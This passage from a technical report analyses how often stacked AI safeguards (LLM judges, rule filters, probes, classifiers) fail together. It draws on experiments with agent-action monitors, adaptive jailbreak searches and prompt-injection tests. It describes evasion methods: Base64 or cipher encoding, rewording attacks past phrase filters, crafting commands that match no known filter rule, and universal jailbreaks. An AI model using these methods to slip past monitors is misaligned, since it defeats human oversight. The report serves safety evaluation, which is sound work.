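Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the open-weight judges' performance. Adjusting for it left the average correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged, moving it from 0.465 to 0.467. But the open-weight judges' errors had almost no correlation with the frontier judges' errors, so they are a poor guide to what frontier judges find hard. Yang estimated difficulty from the judges themselves and attributed a larger share of the dependence to it. The experiments so far have not settled how much of the dependence comes from training.

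Some shared "errors" may be disagreements with a questionable answer key. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than the human graders on six of the seven datasets with graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the humans may have followed conventions that were not in the instructions. Kohli's answer key uses the majority vote even where people were almost evenly split. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, so ambiguity is not the main explanation in Kohli's study.

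*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because two forecasters who both put an event at 70% will both be off by 30 points if it happens, even if they reached that number independently. The human figure also comes from earlier research on other questions, so comparing the two figures does not reliably show how much more alike the models' errors are than people's.

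Multiple-choice questions distort the results in another way, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions on which at least one model had always been right, every model failed on 10 of them. Multiple choice can also create shared error patterns unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one very small model.

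Of these studies, a test by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to harmful requests. It used PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset of human preferences between answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the human choice 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The correlation for three Gemini models was only 0.32, so on this task the judges from different companies made more similar errors than those from the same company. This is a reason not to rely on a change of vendor to avoid shared errors. However, the judges were choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether to block one, and nobody was rewriting the answers to get past them.

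## Experiments on stacked safeguards with fixed test cases

A few experiments have run several safeguards on the same harmful cases and counted how many cases got past every safeguard. Yang's, the most thorough, tested five automatic checks on actions an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a company's database or posting a password in public.

### Five checks on 1,119 actions

One of the five checks is a rule filter with 174 text patterns. The other four are general-purpose language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each check reads the proposed action and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review (refer the action to a human).

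Of the 1,119 actions, 560 are labeled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang counts misses on the "block" actions and false alarms on the "allow" actions, and leaves out the "warn" actions. The actions come from three sets, and the rule filter had an advantage on two of them. Its developers had tuned it on the first set, of 300 actions, and had written new rules when actions in the second set, of 630, exposed gaps. Only the third set, of 189 actions involving cloud services, databases and similar systems, was new to the filter. A language model helped write that set, and it includes only actions on which a human annotator, working blind, agreed with the label, so its actions are probably clearer than real ones.

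The judges did not see the written description that came with each action, because many descriptions name the threat. An additional judge from DeepSeek stopped all 87 dangerous actions in the third set when it saw the descriptions, but failed to stop 7 of them when it did not.

No humans took part, so it is unclear how to score a referral. It is nearly as good as a block if a careful reviewer reads every referred action, and a miss if nobody does. Yang reports every result both ways. The figures below count referrals as misses unless noted.

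### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang compares stacks by the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus are the two judges whose shared misses gave a beta of 0.46 earlier. With referrals counted as catches, each judge missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. The formula gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer.

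If two safeguards have the same miss rate and always miss the same cases, the result is 1. If their miss rates differ, total dependence gives a higher number, which Yang calls the floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of cases and another misses 10%. If the worse safeguard misses every case that the better one misses, the joint miss rate is 1%, so the worse safeguard adds nothing. The formula still gives 1.33, which makes the stack seem worth a third of a layer more than one safeguard.

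The floor can be much higher than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with a classifier that approves or blocks commands on their behalf in the company's coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers missed 86.4% and the classifier missed 11.0%, or 116 commands. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. Both therefore missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, which gives 1.92 equivalent layers. The floor for these miss rates is 1.88, so a result close to 2 does not show that the misses were almost independent. The testers and the classifier were alternatives rather than layers in a working stack, but few developers publish the counts needed for this calculation.

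### Judges paired with judges and with rules

The table shows six of the ten possible pairs among the rule filter and the four original judges. The expected numbers come from multiplying the separate miss rates.

| Pair | Actions both missed, of 560 | Expected if independent | Equivalent layers (95% interval) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 1.22 (1.16–1.27) | 1.15 |
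| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 35 | 8 | 1.32 (1.24–1.41) | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | 31 | 7 | 1.34 (1.25–1.44) | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | 32 | 11 | 1.44 (1.35–1.55) | 1.17 |
| Rule filter and Claude Haiku | 14 | 11 | 1.86 (1.67–2.14) | 1.01 |
| Rule filter and Claude Opus | 7 | 8 | 2.09 (1.83–2.53) | 1.06 |

The six pairs of judges fall between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the four pairs that combine the rule filter with a judge fall between 1.86 and 2.09. Phi ranges from 0.33 to 0.60 (median 0.43) for pairs of judges and from −0.03 to 0.05 (median 0.01) for pairs that include the rule filter. The four judges together missed 19 actions, and adding the rule filter cut that to 2.

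Counting referrals as catches makes the split between pairs of judges and pairs that include the rule filter somewhat less clear. Phi ranges from 0.15 to 0.60 for pairs of judges, with a median of 0.34, and from −0.04 to 0.04 for pairs that include the rule filter. The 90% intervals for the three pairs of Claude judges start at 0.32 or higher, well above the intervals for the rule-filter pairs. The intervals for GPT-5.5's pairs with the Claude judges start between 0.04 and 0.12 and overlap with those for the rule-filter pairs.

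Using a second judge from another company brought no clear gain. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge scored slightly higher than all-Claude pairs, but GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older run with no record of the exact model version or settings. The DeepSeek judge has complete records, and its pairs with each of the other judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, much the same as two Claude models. The pair of DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 came to 1.26.

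The gap between pairs of judges and pairs that included the rule filter also persisted across model versions, although miss rates changed. With referrals counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Yet in that later run, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs with the rule filter were worth 1.88 to 2.18. If this holds more widely, an analyst could reuse an estimate of dependence for longer than an estimate of miss rates.

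### How far the rule filter's result can be trusted

A phi near zero does not prove independence when there are so few joint misses. The rule filter and Claude Opus missed the same 7 of 560 actions, or 1.3%, if referrals count as catches. The 95% interval for that rate extends to 2.6%, nearly twice the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang also tested for independence directly with the odds ratio, which is the odds that one safeguard misses when the other has missed, divided by the odds that it misses when the other has not. Independence gives a ratio of 1. Before running the test, Yang decided to accept a pair as practically independent only if its whole 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. With referrals counted as catches, none of the four pairs passed. The intervals were 0.31 to 10.02 with GPT-5.5, 0.56 to 2.32 with Haiku, 0.37 to 1.79 with Opus and 0.36 to 1.35 with Sonnet.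 With referrals counted as misses, only the interval with Sonnet (0.51 to 1.59) fell inside the limits, and it no longer did after a correction for testing four pairs. All four pairs passed a looser test, which counted referrals as catches and required only that phi be below 0.30. Passing it is weak evidence of independence, because GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet, a pair whose misses were clearly linked, also passed.

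The contrast between rules and judges also depends on pooling the three sets. Comparing each pair that includes the rule filter with each pair of judges gives 24 comparisons. In the pooled data, the intervals overlap in none of these comparisons when calculated by one method, and in 2 when calculated by a more conservative one. Within any single set, they overlap in at least 22.

The rule filter missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) on the third set, the only one its developers had not used to improve it. It missed about 6% on each of the other two. A safeguard that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of those the other safeguard misses, even if the two are independent. Pairing a judge with the filter beat pairing two judges in all 12 comparisons on the second set, but in only 1 of 12 on the third.

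Another team's collection of 558 risky shell scripts gave an even weaker result. The rule filter failed to stop 77% of them, and the judges failed to stop 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, pairs of the rule filter and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule filter overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but it would have been badly wrong to assume that the filter and a judge were independent on these scripts. Much of the overlap arose because many of the scripts were hard to catch and got past nearly every safeguard.

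### Why solo accuracy is a poor guide

The three Claude judges together missed 32 dangerous actions. The rule filter would have caught 28 of these and GPT-5.5 would have caught 13, even though GPT-5.5 missed fewer dangerous actions on its own (9.8%, compared with 13.9% for the rule filter). A developer choosing a fourth safeguard by its solo miss rate would therefore have picked GPT-5.5, the less effective addition.

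Improving a safeguard does not always make the stack safer. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the filter, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. However, the improved filter caught none of the actions that had previously got past both it and any three of the judges. The new rules made most of their catches on the third set, where all four judges had already caught the same actions. Yang warns against generalising from a single rule pack. Conversely, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but still caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed.

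A safeguard's score when tested alone can also mislead if the safeguard sees only part of the traffic in the stack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a stack in which two layers without a language model settle most decisions and pass the remaining 3.1% to a language-model judge. When tested alone on all decisions, the judge blocked 95.4% of attacks. The harm tree should use the judge's miss rate on the decisions that the other layers could not settle, which are probably harder.

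Even a single model's refusal rate can depend on the software around it. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), a DeepSeek model running in one agent program refused a malicious add-on every time. In two other programs, the same model let the add-on through in 90% and 95% of trials. The first program labels text from other agents, which seems to help the model recognise an attack. This was the most extreme combination in the tests. Still, a miss rate measured in one product may be badly wrong for another built on the same model.

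### How to count a referral

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the other checks referred between 2 and 17. The scoring of referrals therefore changed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better if a referral counted as a catch:

- Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of any judge, instead of an ordinary 9.8%.
- Its phi with the Claude judges was 0.15 to 0.25, instead of at least 0.33.
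- It caught 21 actions that the three Claude judges missed, instead of 13.
- The apparent benefit of using a second vendor was about twice as large.
- The rule filter's advantage over a second judge on the 630-action set was statistically significant in only 6 of 12 comparisons, instead of all 12.

An event tree can avoid this choice by giving referrals their own branch. GPT-5.5 let 8 of the 560 actions through and referred 47. If a reviewer misses 10% of the referred actions, about 13 get through in total, or 2.3%. If the reviewer misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 49 get through, or 8.7%, which is nearly four times as many.

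### Looking for the cause of the overlap

To test whether judges miss the same actions because those actions are hard to catch, Yang estimated each action's difficulty from whether other safeguards missed it, then calculated how much of each pair's excess joint misses this explained. When estimated from the other two judges, difficulty explained 62% of the excess, or 54% if referrals count as catches. Adding the rule filter to the estimate lowered those figures to 48% and 32%. The filter's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model, so including them makes the estimate noisier. No way of estimating difficulty is obviously correct, so the share of the excess due to difficulty remains unknown.

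Two judges were less likely to both miss an encoded or indirect command than a plain one, which suggests that a shared blind spot for disguised commands does not explain the rest. That evidence is thin, because it rests on at most three joint misses for any pair.

### Which safeguards stop which threats

Yang compared only two mechanisms, text patterns and chat models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a third at Anthropic, a probe on the protected model. They compared it with two separate classifiers made from language models, using about 7,000 earlier attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than averaging the scores of the two classifiers, which costs more to run.

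The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three learned from similar data and came from one company. This suggests that using a different mechanism may matter more than using a different supplier. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between scores, not between misses, so an analyst cannot use it as phi.

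Guard models may share a weakness to encoded text. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them and found that their accuracy varied with the type of attack. Encoding a prompt in Base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher made it harder for them to detect harmful intent. In a harm tree, such an encoding could be a common cause of failure under every guard model's branch.

Safeguards outside the model sometimes stop attacks that instructions to the model do not. *Silent Egress* (2026) studied web content that tricks an agent into leaking data. When the agent was told more firmly to ignore such tricks, the leak rate was still 67% over 30 runs. Network rules worked well when the attacker's address was clearly outside the permitted list. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output stopped every leak of a planted secret in 15,000 attacks.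 Without the filter, a stack of several defences that relied on the model itself still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each such defence alone. A harm tree that records only whether a leak occurred would not show this reduction in severity.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to match safeguards to threats using simple simulated chatbots. One had a filter for suspicious phrases, another had only usage limits, and a third had both along with a login for its tools and a filter for leaked credentials. The table counts the successful attacks that a scanner found in each. (A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.)

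| Threat | No safeguards | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, usage limits appear to stop jailbreaks only because the scanner sent its attacks in quick succession from one address and the chatbot rejected anything beyond five requests a second. When Maiorano sent a different set of 60 attacks more slowly, usage limits alone stopped none of them. An analyst who relied on the table alone would count two layers of protection against jailbreaks, when an attacker who sends requests slowly faces only one.

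### Developers' figures for whole stacks

Developers more often publish a single result for a whole stack. This can be the right data for a harm tree if they also report the result without the safeguards. LlamaFirewall is a set of safeguards for AI agents that Meta uses in production, according to Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that LlamaFirewall reduced the success rate of attacks in a standard test from 17.6% to 1.7%. The safeguards therefore let through about a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That conditional rate includes the effect of any dependence between the layers, at least for those attacks.

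A test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs allows the same calculation for OpenAI's coding agent. Without safeguards, 19.0% of attacks hidden in web pages and other content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, 5.8% succeeded, so the reviewer missed about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

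None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier switched on. But without it, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the company's latest models, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios tried ten times each. If the ten tries at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, zero successes show only that the true success rate is probably below about 4%, compared with 0.4% for 720 independent attempts.

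McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues used an open-source pipeline of classifiers to reduce the success rate of three existing attacks to 0% on one dataset. This result provides little evidence about what would happen if one layer were removed.

Adding a layer sometimes raises the miss rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version of its two-stage classifier. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage checks only those. The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

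| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In this two-stage classifier, a dangerous action gets through if either stage clears it, so the misses belong under an OR gate. Multiplying the two miss rates would treat them as inputs to an AND gate, which is a bigger mistake than assuming independence. The second stage is designed to prevent false alarms and does so very well. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

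Many developers use cascades like this to save money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one that sends an input to a language model only when a probe's score falls between two thresholds. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. The second classifier, like a human reviewer who sees only escalated answers, could not stop anything the probe did not send to it.

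### Average cases and worst cases

All these dependence figures are averages over particular sets of cases, and small changes to the cases can matter a lot. Maiorano had a language model reword the slower attacks without changing their aim. The phrase filter blocked 4 of 20 jailbreaks in their original wording but only 5 of 100 reworded ones. For attempts to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of the 40 reworded versions.

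Longer tests can also expose weaknesses. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the attacks escalated from round to round, and one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds.

Yang's best pairing, the rule filter and Claude Opus, is just as vulnerable. Together they let through 1.3% of dangerous actions, counting referrals as catches. An attacker who has read the 174 rules can write commands that match none of them, so the filter misses every one. Even if Claude Opus catches those commands at its usual rate, the pair's miss rate rises to 10.5%, the same as for Claude Opus alone.

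## Experiments on stacked safeguards against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who keeps trying can make safeguards fail together even if they fail independently on ordinary requests. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, and 1% get past both. Some attackers then rework their requests until one gets past both. If these successful versions make up 5% of harmful requests (not counting failed tries), each safeguard misses 14.5%, and 6% get past both. Multiplying the two miss rates would predict 2.1%. Phi rises from 0 to 0.31, although neither safeguard has changed.

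Ordinary requests get past every layer of a stack only at its average joint miss rate, but an attacker can keep trying until one does. If one harmful request in 1,000 gets past every layer, an attacker who tries 3,000 unrelated requests has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. A stack's security against an attacker depends on whether any request gets past every layer and how hard that request is to find, and the average joint miss rate doesn't measure either of these.

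### Three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests this most directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Automated attackers tried to make each model help with 100 harmful behaviours, in three runs.

The safeguards were a guard model, two probes at different depths of the network, a filter for improbable wording, a filter for odd strings of characters, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, and a voting method that has the model answer several altered copies of each prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions about them:

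- Do the same *behaviours* get through, when the attacker can tailor a prompt to each safeguard?
- Does the same *prompt* get through, when both safeguards see it?
- What gets through the *assembled stack*, when the attacker goes after all of it at once?

The answers can differ widely. Suppose an attacker can get weapon-making instructions past either of two safeguards, but each time with a prompt that the other would catch. The behaviour gets past each safeguard when they are tested separately, but neither prompt gets past the pair. A third prompt might still get past both, and only an attack on the pair would find it. The formula that turns phi into a joint miss rate applies to the second question, because it is valid only when both safeguards judge the same prompts.

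### Two attacks agree even without safeguards

When each safeguard around Vicuna faced its own attacker, the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had phis between 0.49 and 0.65 across behaviours. Because the attack has a random element, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran it three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. Those runs succeeded on many of the same behaviours, with an average phi of 0.62 between them, so the similar phis for the safeguard pairs may not mean that the safeguards share a serious weakness.

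Five of the 15 pairs came out above 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind that average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair clearly exceeds the agreement that the attack produces by itself. (Pairs that include the guard model had phis near zero, because it blocked almost everything and left little to correlate.)

Much of the agreement arises because some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. Adjusting for how often the undefended model produced each behaviour cut the average phi by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2, the same adjustment cut it by only 34%, so the 71% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models.

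Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. Their results are evidence against treating a high phi between two safeguards as enough to show that the shared model makes both fail. The shared model could still be a cause, because a weakness in it would also appear as difficulty. To separate the model's effect from difficulty, an experiment would have to change the model and keep the safeguards the same.

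The results don't show independence either, because a phi of about 0.6 is far from zero. A harm tree has to account for this correlation whatever its cause.

### When both safeguards see the same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected 800 prompts that the attacks on Vicuna had produced and gave each one to all seven safeguards. Four safeguards blocked almost none of the prompts (0, 0, 7 and 30), while the guard model blocked 786.

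The two safeguards that blocked nothing didn't change any of the model's answers, so each had a phi of 1 with the other and with the undefended model. A phi of 1 between two safeguards would normally suggest that they share every weakness. Testing the undefended model on the same prompts is an easy way to catch cases where the safeguards had no effect.

A high block rate can mislead as well. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the outcomes barely differed from those with no safeguard (phi 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. An analyst who entered a 36% miss rate for that probe would credit it with the model's own refusals.

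### What six layers let through

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately can predict the stack's result by counting the behaviours that got past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that prediction with the results of attacking the assembled stack directly.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
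| Vicuna, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The seven-layer results are too close to zero to show much. Without the guard model, the prediction was too low on both models. On Vicuna, the remaining six layers were predicted to beat the best single layer by 17 percentage points, but they beat it by 7. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and no pair let through less than its stronger member alone.

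Multiplying the six separate rates on Vicuna would have predicted about 14%, a much worse estimate. Part of the error arises because each rate includes cases where the model itself refused, so the product counts those refusals six times. This part is unrelated to any dependence between the safeguards. The model's refusal should be one event in the tree, and each safeguard's miss rate should be measured on prompts that would have worked without that safeguard.

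Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that even the count of behaviours was too low because layers interact when combined, but randomness in the attack could explain much of the gap. The attack succeeded against undefended Vicuna on 74% of behaviours in an average run, but with a phi of 0.62 between runs, it would succeed in both of two runs on only about 67%. Requiring success in two separate tests therefore lowers the prediction by about 7 points even without safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. The prediction is unsafe to rely on under either explanation, but the gaps are weak evidence that combining layers makes them less effective.

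The evidence that the layers interact is stronger for harmless requests. The seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. On another set, it refused 398 of 400. With these settings the stack would be useless as a product, so its 2.3% miss rate is lower than a developer could achieve in practice.

### The same guard model against another attacker

All the attack results so far come from one automated search, which tried a median of 720 prompts per behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests with a different kind of search, which tried only 24. The table shows the share of attempts in which Vicuna gave harmful help.

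| Safeguard | Plain requests | Long search | Short search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 74% | 22% |
| Deeper probe | 3% | 73% | 21% |
| Vote over altered copies | 3% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The short search did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where it succeeded six times as often. Its smaller budget cannot explain that, so the guard model must be weaker against this kind of attack. Of the attempts on the guard model, 81% still failed, but so did 78% of those on the undefended model. (The defended runs got extra search, so this comparison is a little unfair to the guard model.)

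A test with fixed requests would also have given the wrong ranking. The deeper probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts from the long search. The filter for improbable wording blocked every prompt from another attack but none from the long search. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of stack, attacker and model.

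The numbers from these experiments should not go into a tree for a current product, because the models are small and old, the attacks used single messages, and an automated grader decided which answers were harmful. A person checked 618 answers, mostly ones the grader had found difficult, and labeled 494 harmful, compared with the grader's 402. Both sets of labels gave the same result when the safeguards were compared with the undefended model. The phis are also not directly comparable with Yang's, which came from fixed actions that were not adapted to the safeguards.

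### The case for layers

Developers defend layering partly because it makes attacks take more effort, and because a failed attempt can alert the developer, who can ban the account or repair the weakness. These experiments leave out both effects.

There is good evidence that breaking AI safeguards has become harder. The red team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which attacks systems to test them, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), also from AISI, adds that breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content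 took ten minutes. Developers seem to have made jailbreaking harder mainly where they invested in doing so.

The cost of attacks shows a similar pattern. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a Californian research nonprofit, describes running identical automated attacks on four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. Finding one that worked across every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost over $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

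Several hours or $14,000 would deter a casual user, but probably not an organised group. AISI broke every system covered by the government's report. In 2026 its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

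Banning attackers could reduce their odds of success more than adding another filter would. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned. Without bans, an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually succeed, but here the ban comes first about 91% of the time. If the attacker can open ten accounts with the same odds, the chance of success rises to 61%. The benefit of bans depends on how easily banned attackers can return, which tests of prompts do not measure.

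Claude Fable 5 is an example of a developer repairing safeguards after a bypass. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and within three days the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same work, and said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. The 99% figure applies to a known technique and does not measure how long an attacker would need to find another.

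OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fuller account of a layered defence. When tested without its other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then searched for jailbreaks against the model with its safeguards, found new ones that got help with developing software exploits, and added protections against them. Four outside red teams could see which layer had blocked an attempt, but they found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

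That is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. If each team counts as one independent campaign, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attackers' success rate is still 53%. Because the teams had extra access, their failure is stronger evidence that ordinary attackers would fail too, though a real attacker may have more time.

OpenAI also says that it trains the model's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The aim is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, and their programs still failed together. Joint miss rates would show whether the separate training worked. In an account of its collaboration with AISI, OpenAI says it let AISI switch off selected safeguards while testing others, which gives OpenAI a way to collect these rates.

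In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps with barriers throughout. If an attack needs five forbidden answers and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five is one in 100,000. But a universal jailbreak is a common cause of failure for the whole chain. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker has one that works at every step, the chance of getting all five answers is at least 5%. The extra steps still give the developer more opportunities to notice the attack, which is the better reason to value them.

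### Entering an attacker in the tree

Some designers try to allow for dependence by adjusting the product of the layers' miss rates. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, multiplies estimated bypass rates and then applies

adjusted rate = (product of the rates)^(1 − rho) × (worst layer's rate)^rho,

where rho runs from 0 for independence to 1 for total dependence. If the layers have equal miss rates, a rho of 0.5 gives the geometric mean that the Lewis panel criticised in the reactor study. And whatever rho the analyst chooses, the result cannot exceed the worst layer's estimated rate, while an attacker who adapts can push each layer's own miss rate far above the estimate.

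A single event, "this attacker gets past the assembled stack", is better than an AND gate over the layers. Its probability should come from tests in which people or programs similar to that attacker try to get past the whole stack. If the tests did not include bans, the analyst can add a separate event for whether the developer stops the attacker before the attack succeeds.

The event should cover a whole campaign with a stated budget, as with a design basis threat, rather than a single prompt. OpenAI's tests of Astra against attackers who adapt over several messages work this way. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts the budget allows.

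The tree then needs a branch for each type of attacker, because people who can beat the safeguards are often better at the later steps too. The figures in this example are invented.

| Attacker | Share of attackers | Gets past the stack | Then causes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Persistent amateur | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Skilled team | 1% | 60% | 30% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives a 0.18% chance that a randomly chosen attacker causes the harm. Skilled teams account for 99% of it. An analyst who averaged over attackers first would multiply a 0.87% chance of getting past the stack by a 0.48% chance of causing the harm and get 0.004%, about 44 times too low. Averaging first ignores that skill makes success more likely at both steps, which separate branches take into account.

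The least well-supported number in such a table will usually be the skilled team's chance of getting past the stack. A red team's failure to get past it doesn't justify entering zero, and a success shows only that attackers at least as capable can do it. When there is little evidence, the analyst can run the tree with a low and a high value, such as 5% and 60%. In this example, the total rises from 0.017% to 0.18%, so testing this one event better would be more useful than measuring every layer's miss rate precisely.

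Attackers are not independent of one another either, since one may publish a jailbreak that the others can copy. The analyst can represent this with a shared event, "a working jailbreak is in circulation", which raises the chance of success in every branch until the developer fixes the weakness. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks measures two of the inputs. One is how easily someone can obtain the technique, which affects how many types of attacker will have it. The other is how many harmful tasks it works for, which affects how many steps it unlocks.

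If the top event is harm from AI in general, the tree also needs an OR gate over the models an attacker could use. An attacker who fails against a well-defended model can switch to another that is capable enough for the task. By FAR.AI's figures, switching would cut the cost of a universal jailbreak from over $14,000 to $58, and adding safeguards to the better-defended model would not raise that lower cost.

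## Benchmark statistics on capability as a cause shared by many steps

A better AI model, like greater skill, makes an attacker more likely to succeed at every step of an attack. A harm tree for a cyberattack might have separate basic events for finding a target, writing a phishing message, exploiting a software flaw, moving through the network and stealing the data. If the model is more capable than the analyst assumed, all five probabilities are probably too low. General capability is the latent common cause, and benchmark scores are evidence of how strongly it links the steps.

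### Five steps and two models

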